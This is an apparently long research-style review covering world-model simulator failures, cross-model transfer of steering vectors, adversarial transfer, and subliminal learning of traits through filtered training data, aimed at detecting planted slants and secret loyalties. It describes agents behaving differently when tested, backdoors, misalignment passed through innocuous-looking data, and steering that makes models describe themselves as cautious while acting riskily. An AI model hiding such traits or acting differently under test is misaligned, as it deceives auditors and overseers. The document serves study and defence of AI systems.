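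A simulator that predicts more accurately may not produce a policy that works. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the published simulator, all of which predicted the test physics better than the original at one and eight steps. Thirteen of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that made the robot walk. These results come from one robot, simulated data and a physics model that Singh built, with no test on hardware.

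### Disturbed inputs and trusted forecasts

Someone could also try to cause such errors on purpose. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), a single-author preprint from April, groups the technical threats into five categories: disturbed sensor inputs, poisoned training data, compounding errors, conditions unlike the training data, and repeated queries that let an outsider copy the model or recover private data from it. Parmar adds that the agent itself might learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training, exploit errors in predicted reward, or use its simulator to predict when people are testing it and behave differently then. Parmar bases these agent risks on theory and earlier work on other systems, and acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated them directly in leading world models.

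In the paper's experiment, Parmar built a small recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, then slightly altered its first observation and tracked the error in its latent state for 30 steps. Parmar compared this with the error in a network without memory, which received a fresh disturbance at each step. Over 200 trials, the recurrent network's error was 2.26 times the other network's at the first step, 1.01 times at the second and 0.021 times at the fifth. Further training on disturbed inputs cut the first-step ratio to 0.92.

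Parmar interprets this as evidence for attacks that persist through a planned sequence. But the paper defines a persistent attack as one whose ratio stays far above 1 after the first step, and this attack's ratio didn't. The effect on reward was tiny, −0.5065 instead of −0.5056 over 30 steps. The network's weights were random, and the paper describes no prior training on an environment. The first-step ratio was 0.65 for a variant with randomness in its state and about 0.026 (0.0087 elsewhere in the paper) for a test copy of DreamerV3 running on dummy images. Parmar warns against applying the 2.26 figure to full-scale systems. The paper's checklist recommends a ratio below 5 at the tenth step. The undefended network's ratio at that step was 0.000126, so it would have met this recommendation.

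Parmar's other main claim is that people trust simulators too much because the forecasts look like detailed scenes and exact trajectories. Operators learn how far to trust a system from its usual performance, which is a poor guide to rare failures. This is plausible, but Parmar supports it with older research on automation and ran no user study. A direct test would show one group of operators forecasts as video and another group the same forecasts as plain numbers, make some of the forecasts wrong, and count how often each group overrules the system.

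Parmar recommends showing operators how uncertain a forecast is, which helps only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. The ANYmal simulator estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictors. Singh found that the predictors disagreed more where errors were larger. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. An operator who saw those ranges would think the forecasts were far more precise than they were.

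### Reading a simulator's state

Probes can show whether the latent state contains what the agent needs to respond to. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR, used probes on two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from a random image.

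Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. The table shows how well linear probes on each simulator's best layer recovered these positions in Breakout, measured by R². R² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than always guessing the average scores below 0.

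| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence that the simulators have learned something, because a probe can read both straight from the pixels. The results for the ball are better evidence, but its vertical position, which shows how soon the player must have the paddle in place, is the least readable of the four quantities. In Pong, where the screen is simpler, R² for the ball was 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

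The choice of probe and layer can change the conclusion. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while a small neural network probe scored 0.91. Someone using only the linear probe there would have wrongly concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball's horizontal position.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probe directions. The strength of the push correlated with the size of the change in the predictions at 0.96 or higher, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the simulator uses these directions. But this test measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way, and Zhang reports no comparison with pushes in random directions. The edits to the Manhattan taxi network were better evidence because they produced the turn that suited the new position.

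The probes also used single frames, and Zhang notes that they may miss information that builds up over time, such as movement. To check planning, someone would have to apply the probes to imagined states as well. A simulator might represent a pedestrian accurately while they are in the camera's view but no longer represent them five steps into an imagined sequence.

### Checks before and after training the policy

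The first comparison needs recordings that the simulator didn't train on. The checker starts the simulator from a recorded moment, gives it the actions that the agent took in the recording, and runs it for as many steps as the agent plans or trains over. The checker then compares the simulated sequence with the recorded one, separately for each situation and each group of people affected. The direction of the errors matters, because a simulator that underestimates how often cyclists fall is more dangerous than one that overestimates it. The number of independent cases also matters, because a thousand overlapping clips of three wheelchair users provide evidence about only three people.

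Probes can help explain the failures this check finds. If the simulator's forecasts for wheelchair users are poor, a probe can test whether their position is missing from the latent state from the start or fades during the imagined sequence. Challagundla and colleagues designed an interface that labels sequences as real, imagined or planned, and records "surprise", the gap between the state the simulator predicted and the one it infers from the next observation. A checker could compare average surprise across groups while the agent runs. Challagundla and colleagues report that their software slows each step by about 12% when no analysis is running, but they have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on a model that takes no actions.

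Recorded actions can't expose every error, because a new policy may do things that nobody recorded. The checker therefore also has to run policies outside the simulator, in an independent physics model, on a closed course or in supervised use. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a useful test that ranks several policies by simulated and by real performance, then compares the rankings. The checker should include policies that do suspiciously well in the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) automates the search for such policies by training an opponent to find the one with the largest gap between predicted and real value. To check for unfairness, the checker could use the same method to find the policy with the largest gap between predicted and real harm to one group.

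### Whether the simulation is close enough

How accurate a simulator must be depends on its use. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford argue that policymakers should ask whether a simulated environment matches reality closely enough to train a system, test it or guide a real decision. An architect presenting a hospital wing may need only convincing pictures. A city planning for floods needs correct geometry and physics, and a robot needs repeated tests in varied real conditions. A realistic video doesn't meet either standard, since it can show realistic-looking water flowing in the wrong way.

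The brief warns especially against training and testing a system in the same simulator. In the skidding example, the fast car would score 9 and appear better than the slow one, although its real value is 5. A public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle could easily face this problem, because the company selling the shuttle often owns the most useful simulator of it. The agency then can't tell a safe vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the seller chose. Zhang and colleagues want outsiders to run the tests and choose the test conditions.

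The Stanford HAI brief concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use, and that regulators should keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. It also opposes rigid regulation at this stage. That caution about regulation deserves some scrutiny, because Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs. The call for outside testing is harder to attribute to those interests, since it would make such companies' products slower and more expensive to approve.

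Field tests will still miss rare conditions, so the brief recommends monitoring after deployment and a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. After a collision, investigators could use that record to find out whether the system failed to detect a wheelchair user or detected them and chose a dangerous action anyway. They would also need a record of the sequences the system imagined to find out whether it had predicted the person's path wrongly.

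## Testing whether steering carries over from one model to another

A party direction found in one model may do nothing in another, as in the earlier example where two models' party directions were at right angles. How much this happens in practice depends on how similarly real models arrange their representations, and researchers disagreed about that throughout 2026.

### Counting shared neighbours

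The best-known claim that different models form similar representations is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. One explanation they suggested is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ.

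Researchers compare two models by giving them the same items and checking whether the items that have similar activations in one model also do in the other. Comparing the activations number by number would be pointless, because the models may have different numbers of activations and use them differently. A common measure is neighbour overlap. For each item, researchers list the k items with the closest activations in each model, then calculate the share that appears on both lists.

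Suppose the items are ten job titles and k is 3. One model's nearest neighbours for "nurse" are "midwife", "doctor" and "carer", and the other's are "midwife", "doctor" and "teacher". The lists share two of the three titles, so "nurse" scores 0.67. The overall score is the average over all ten titles.

That 0.67 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because a random arrangement of the titles would score 0.33 on average. Each of the nine other titles would have a 3 in 9 chance of being among the second model's three nearest neighbours for "nurse". *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level for n items and k neighbours is k/(n − 1). With 1,000 items and ten neighbours, it is about 0.01, so a score of 0.33 would be strong evidence of similarity.

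Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses more of the geometry than neighbour overlap does. For each model, it builds a table of the similarity between every pair of items, then scores how well the two tables match from 0 to 1. If one model stretched its long distances but kept all distances in the same order, neighbour overlap would stay the same, but CKA could fall.

### The dispute over what converges

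Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. When models have many activations relative to the number of test items, CKA can be well above zero even if they have nothing in common. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 32-layer models have 1,024, so a high score by chance is more likely.

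To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that one model's activations for "nurse" might be compared with the other's for "captain". They repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers on many shuffled versions and find a threshold, c, that few of the shuffled scores exceed. They then correct the real score, s, to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if s is below c. Two small models with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20 would get a corrected score of 0.375.

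After the correction, CKA and similar measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap kept rising. The distances between neighbours showed no comparable agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on how similar they are. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through intermediate items. The score is the share of links that both models' trees contain. It covers the whole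 set but ignores exact distances, and it still rose with model capacity after the correction.

You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are a and b, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, the link counts for exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ). With τ = 1, a link that is 20% longer in one model counts for 0.83. With τ = 0.01, it counts for almost nothing, and even a 1% difference reduces the credit to 0.37. As τ shrank, agreement weakened and stopped growing with capacity, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that structure converges more than geometry does. That comparison seems right, but two models could fail the strict tests and still have distances similar enough to convert a vector between them.

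Shi, Han and colleagues question both results in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. Every minimum spanning tree contains those links, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links increased with model size.

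Shi and colleagues object that the size correction can hide real convergence. Suppose two large models score 0.60 before correction, above the small models' 0.50, but have a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected score is 0.27, below the small models' 0.375, so the correction turns an upward trend into a downward one. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The threshold comes from the best pair of layers in each shuffle, which need not be the pair where the models really match. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

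Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of test items, and Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses on large test sets. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the fact that the ten nearest neighbours among a million items are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand. When they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the number of items, the score stayed roughly stable in several tests. Two models may therefore agree on broad similarities, such as placing nurses near doctors, but disagree on finer ones, such as which two hospitals are most alike.

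In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) measured something closer to steering. For each word, they calculated the change in a layer's activations that would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They then used a version of CKA that corrects for chance to check whether words with similar vectors in one model also had similar vectors in another. Across 23 language models from five families, agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

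Much of that agreement doesn't depend on what the layers do. Murphy and Brostow measured an agreement of 0.64 using only the fixed list of numbers each model uses to score a word at its output. Agreement also stopped rising at about one billion weights. These results are good evidence that language models share a great deal, but they don't suggest that the largest ones will keep becoming more alike.

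### Models that learn the same map from different tasks

All these studies compare finished models whose training data overlap in unknown ways, so they can't easily show why the models became similar. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on a controlled world of 5,075 real cities, each identified by a number. The models never received the cities' coordinates, only the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross.

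Models trained on a single task arranged the same cities very differently. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, and angle questions produced something like a flat sheet. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, with CKA levelling off at about 0.85 in most of the layers measured. Different model sizes can't explain the rise, since Park varied the tasks and not the architecture. Nor can better performance, because the models with one task were also highly accurate. (The line-crossing task was an exception. No model learned it alone, but it became learnable alongside any other task.)

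Park's result supports the idea that learning many tasks pushes models towards a common representation, but all his tasks came from one consistent map. Models that learn about firms from different newspapers may not have data that is consistent in this way.

Further training can also undo some of the sharing. Park took a model that had learned all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic using only one task. When that task was angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was distances, the model could use them only for distances. In further tests with several tasks at once, adding certain tasks prevented the model from placing the new cities on its existing map. If the same happens in commercial models, a purchasing assistant trained on a new supplier might store it separately from the old ones. A direction for "reliable supplier"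 that a checker found using the old suppliers might then miss the new one.

### Steering towards 512 concepts

The same method of finding directions can work across models even if each model needs its own directions. In February 2026, a team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan published such a method in *Science*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), they identified and influenced 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. They used large models with public weights, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi.

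An earlier version of the paper, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, explains how the method finds and uses a direction:

1. Label a set of texts according to whether they contain the concept.
2. At each layer, train a predictor to recover the labels from the activations. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, it can fit curved boundaries.
3. For each text, calculate the gradient g, the change in activations that would most affect the predictor's output.
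4. Average the matrix ggᵀ over all the texts and take the direction along which it is largest.
5. While the model runs, add a multiple of that layer's direction to the activations at every layer and for every token.

The fourth step keeps information that a plain average would lose. If the gradients for two texts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their average is zero, but the first entry of ggᵀ is 4 for both, which shows that the first activation matters. The calculation discards the sign, so something else, such as the labels, has to determine which of the two opposite directions strengthens the concept. To steer towards several concepts at once, Beaglehole and colleagues add the concepts' vectors together.

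The final method needed fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find and steer a concept. The researchers used it to make models' answers more politically biased and conspiratorial. One steered model attributed a satellite image of the Earth to a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

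The researchers also found newer and larger models more steerable, which suggests that scale won't make models resistant to steering by someone who holds the weights. The method learns directions from the activations of the model it steers, so this finding isn't evidence that a vector transfers between models. They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

### What a model reports and what it does

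A steering vector can change what a model writes about itself without changing its decisions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. The models played two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon. Going further brings a larger reward but risks a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks in everyday life.

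Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They added each vector at the same layers and relative strength during the games and the questionnaires. They used random vectors as a baseline and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. The table gives median effects in those standard deviations.

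| Source of the vector | Effect in the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the last two groups passed the threshold in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, but in 31 of 40 on the questionnaires. Someone could therefore make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without changing how it plays. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern.

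Those choice vectors don't represent a general appetite for risk either, since a vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The instruction vectors seemed to affect both reports and behaviour, but they partly encoded a cue about quantity. An instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" conveys both risk and a large number. When the researchers removed directions for such cues, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the choice vectors.

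The vectors that changed reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine one of each. When both vectors pushed the same way, reported and actual risk-taking matched 91% of the time. When they reversed the vector for reports, reported and actual risk-taking went in opposite directions 77.4% of the time, up from 8.5%. This rate was between 69% and 89% in each of the four models.

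The experiment covers only one trait, in simple games and fairly small models. But it shows that an operator with access to the weights could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambles. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire would miss this. A questionnaire could also mislead a test of transfer, since a vector from another model might change a model's answers about itself without changing its decisions.

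### Fitting a map between two models

Moving a vector between models requires a mapping between their activations. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) find this mapping by running the same texts through both models. If the rows of A are the first model's activations for each text, and the rows of B are the second's, they choose the matrix T that minimizes the squared difference between AT and B. A vector w in the first model then becomes wT in the second.

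The earlier two-activation models show how this works. Suppose one text produces (2, 1) in the first model and (−1, 2) in the second, and another produces (1, 3) and (−3, 1). The first model's party direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), which happens to equal

0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 3).

A linear map preserves such sums, so in the second model the direction becomes

0.2 × (−1, 2) + 0.2 × (−3, 1) = (−0.8, 0.6).

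The converted vector equals the second model's party direction, so adding three times that vector raises the party score by 3. The two texts could have been about anything, since they were used only to find how the two spaces line up. Real models have thousands of activations, so a reliable map needs many more texts.

Huang and colleagues tested eleven concepts on chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For seven of the concepts, they used two-option questions and measured the probability a model gave to the answer that matched the concept. The table shows these probabilities, in percent, for six of the seven concepts on Llama 3.1.

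| Concept | No steering | Llama 3.1's own vector | Vector from Llama 2 | Vector from Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 20.1 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| Openness to correction | 81.6 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 61.9 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Survival instinct | 43.4 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Flattery of the user | 62.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Making things up | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.7 | 33.0 |

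The converted vectors had almost the same effect as the model's own, including where the model's own vector barely worked. The arithmetic may account for much of this similarity, which would make it weaker evidence for shared concepts. In this test, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept, and the concept's vector was the average difference between activations on those texts. A linear map that accurately reproduces the second model's activations on the texts must also reproduce their average difference, so the converted vector matches the second model's own. A map with thousands of adjustable numbers for each activation can fit a few hundred texts exactly even if the two models have nothing in common.

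A better test is to try a map on concepts that weren't used to fit it. Huang and colleagues fitted maps on texts about one concept, used them to convert vectors for another, and report that the maps generalised well. They also steered a Qwen2 model with seven billion weights using vectors from a Qwen model with half a billion. If that holds more widely, someone could find directions in a small model, with less compute, and then convert them for a large one.

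The measures used in these studies support only limited conclusions about bias. The two-option questions mostly measure how a model describes its own tendencies, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that such descriptions can change while behaviour does not. To measure fairness, Huang and colleagues counted how often the output contained words such as "women" or "female" and treated a lower count as a success, so a model that never mentioned women would get a perfect score.

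### From language models to image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of image descriptions that differed only in one unsafe element. For example, one pair described a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse in the same place. To get a safety direction, they subtracted a language model's average activation for the unsafe descriptions from its average for the safe ones. They then fitted a map from the language model to an image generator using only harmless descriptions, to avoid fitting it on the concept they wanted to transfer.

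The activations of two models can also differ in scale, so Poppi and colleagues rescaled the converted vector to match. If activations for harmless descriptions are typically five times as long in the generator, a vector of length 2 becomes one of length 10. They then added the rescaled vector to the generator's activations at an adjustable strength.

The source models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5, and the targets were four image generators and one video generator. The converted directions reduced unsafe output about as well as directions found in the target model using unsafe examples, and had similar effects on image quality. This is more convincing evidence than a result from a map fitted on the concept itself, because the map used here had no unsafe examples from which to rebuild the direction.

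However, the models are more alike than "from text to images" suggests. An image generator has a text encoder that turns the prompt into activations, and Poppi and colleagues added the vector there in the Flux generators. Two other targets, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, use Qwen models as their text encoders. The study therefore shows mainly that safety directions can be transferred between models that process text, some of which are related.

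Murphy and Brostow tested transfer between less similar models. They fitted a map from one model's word vectors to another's that could rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, then tested it on words left out of the fitting. Between language models, this map recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Such a close fit is not guaranteed, because a network could stretch its internal coordinates and compensate in later layers without changing its outputs, and a rotation would then fit badly.

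They also took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When shown a dog, Qwen3-VL identified an elephant, but only in the part of the picture where they had added the vector. Qwen3-VL had trained on pictures paired with text, so they repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had learned only to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching class above almost all the others, and vectors from the classifiers also steered language models.

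These results cover common words, and the pictures mostly test concrete objects, where the case for shared concepts was already strongest. The 92% figure also comes from comparing the rotation with another converted vector, not with the receiving model's own vector.

A fair test of whether value skews carry over would take a direction such as Tam's party direction in Llama and convert it for another model with a map fitted on texts about cooking and football. The tester would compare its effect on the second model's decisions and written opinions with the effects of that model's own party vector, a random vector of the same length, and a vector converted with a deliberately mismatched map. If the converted vector changed decisions nearly as much as the model's own vector did, and the random and mismatched vectors didn't, finding a skew in one model would substantially help both checkers and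 manipulators find it in another.

### Vectors used without a map

An attacker who can't fit a map is much less likely to succeed. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that produce the same output for every input but whose activations differ by a rotation. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker finds the most damaging vector to add to the first network's activations and adds it unchanged to the second's, the damage is multiplied by cos θ. Here θ is the angle between the direction the first network uses to produce its output and that direction after the rotation.

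In the two-activation example the angle is 90 degrees, so the effect is zero. For a random rotation of H activations, the average size of cos θ is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 activations that is 0.012, so the copied vector has on average about 1% of its original effect. It is also as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion, by Gupta and colleagues' bound.

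Real networks aren't random rotations of one another, so the researchers also trained ten image classifiers with the same design and training pictures, differing only in the random numbers used in training. Small pixel changes that made one network misclassify pictures often worked on the others too. Changes to the activations at later layers worked on the network they were designed for, but rarely on another. Designing a change against several networks at once did not help it transfer at later layers, but sometimes did at the first layer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

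Changes to representations also seldom transferred between language models in tests of attacks on their safeguards, unless the models had similar geometries. Attacks written as text often transferred.

This is consistent with the transfer that Huang and colleagues and Murphy and Brostow found, because a fitted map corrects for the difference in coordinates between two models and copying a vector does not.

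### What an outsider can exploit

Fitting a map requires activations from both models for the same texts, and using the converted vector requires changing the target model's activations while it runs. A customer of a closed chatbot can do neither, however similar the chatbot's representations are to those of a model that anyone can download.

| What two systems share | What may carry over | Access needed to exploit it |
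|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The vector itself | Any copy of the weights to find the vector, and control of the running system to add it |
| A base model, with different post-training | The vector, if post-training left the geometry close | The same, plus a test on the target |
| Similar geometry after separate training | The vector, after someone fits a map | Activations from both models, and control of the running target |
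| Similar responses to the same input | Text that influences the output | An account, or a web page that the target reads |

Anyone who can fit a map from one model to another usually has the target model's weights, so they could find a steering direction in it directly. The *Science* method does this in under a minute. A map mainly saves them from collecting labelled examples for each new model. That can help a defender who doesn't want to handle unsafe material, as in the work of Poppi and colleagues. It would also save effort for a hosting company that wanted to favour one supplier across every model it runs.

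Outsiders can do more when they have access to the base model behind a tool. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors found in post-trained models also worked in related base models. If a company builds its recruitment tool on a model with public weights, an outsider can study that model without access to the company's systems. They still can't add a vector to the tool, but they can learn which concepts it probably associates with a good applicant, test different wordings on their own copy of the base model, and submit the one that works best. The company's post-training may stop this from working, and the outsider would find out only from the tool's responses.

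Text is therefore the most practical way to manipulate models without special access, because every model that reads a page receives the same words, however it stores them. A supplier who rewrites a product page to influence one purchasing assistant may influence several. A checker can test for this by running a suspicious page through several unrelated models, with and without the suspect passage, and comparing their choices. If the passage changes every model's choice, examining one assistant's activations won't reveal how widely the manipulation works.

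## Finding slants and hidden aims put in through training

A passage on a web page can influence a purchasing assistant only while the assistant is reading the page. If the passage gets into the training data, it can change the weights and so slant every copy of the model. Someone could also hide a slant in training examples that another model wrote, or edit the stored weights directly. In each case, the training data and the model's everyday answers may look normal to someone checking them.

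The simplest thing to plant is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. For example, a purchasing assistant might approve any invoice that contains a certain code. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a more ambitious possibility, a secretly loyal AI that pursues one actor's goals while appearing to operate normally. A purchasing assistant of this kind might favour a supplier in many ways that nobody spelled out during its training.

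### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They call this distillation, and they filter the teacher's outputs to keep unwanted material away from the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether filtering is enough:

1. They gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This was the teacher.
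2. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discarded any output that broke a strict number format, so no reference to owls remained.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student named owls much more often than before, although it had trained only on numbers. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Because these figures include trees and the 12% comes from a different student, they don't measure how much more often one model chose owls after training, though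 people sometimes quote them that way.

More worrying traits also passed to students. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number sequences became misaligned, even when numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. Students trained on the teacher's step-by-step solutions to maths problems also became misaligned, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

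To check whether the filter had missed a hint, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to detect the trait, but neither method detected it reliably. The strongest evidence against a missed hint is that the data did not affect unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, whereas a hint about owls should have affected both. Transfer between different GPT models generally failed too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model.

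### Why the starting weights matter

Each weight in a model affects many outputs, so training that changes one output usually changes others. Suppose a teacher model has only two weights, a and b. Its output on a number task is a + 2b and its owl score is 2a + b. Both weights start at 1, so both outputs are 3. Training the teacher to favor owls moves its weights to a = 1.2 and b = 1.1, which raises its owl score to 3.5 and, as a side effect, its number output to 3.4.

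The student starts at (1, 1) and trains only to match the teacher's number. Its output is initially 0.4 too low. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's effect on the output. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 and b by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08. The new weights, (1.04, 1.08), raise the student's owl score slightly, to 3.16, even though nothing in its training concerned owls.

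The same arithmetic works for any small change. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and g the effect of each weight on the number output. The student's error is g·Δ, so with step size s, the student's weights change by s(g·Δ)g. The dot product of that change with Δ is s(g·Δ)², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs.

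Suppose an unrelated model has the same number output but an owl score of 2a − b. The same training step leaves its owl score at 2 × 1.04 − 1.08 = 1, where it started. That score depends on the weights differently than the teacher's does, so copying the teacher's numbers doesn't copy its liking for owls.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without training on any pictures of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

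The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, because that teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), loosens the condition on the models, reporting in its abstract that the effect occurs only when the two have the same "or behaviourally matched" base models. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one condition that guarantees movement towards the teacher, though other conditions might too. Different starting weights therefore don't let a checker rule out the effect if the two models already behave alike.

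### How easily the effect disappears, and how it can spread

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, α scales the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight table, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

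Nief and colleagues found that the effect was usually weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The table shows how often, in percent, a Qwen student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before this training, the model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

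| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (names Qwen) | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Names ChatGPT instead | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

In tests with cats and eagles, applying the LoRA addition only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word left almost none of it.

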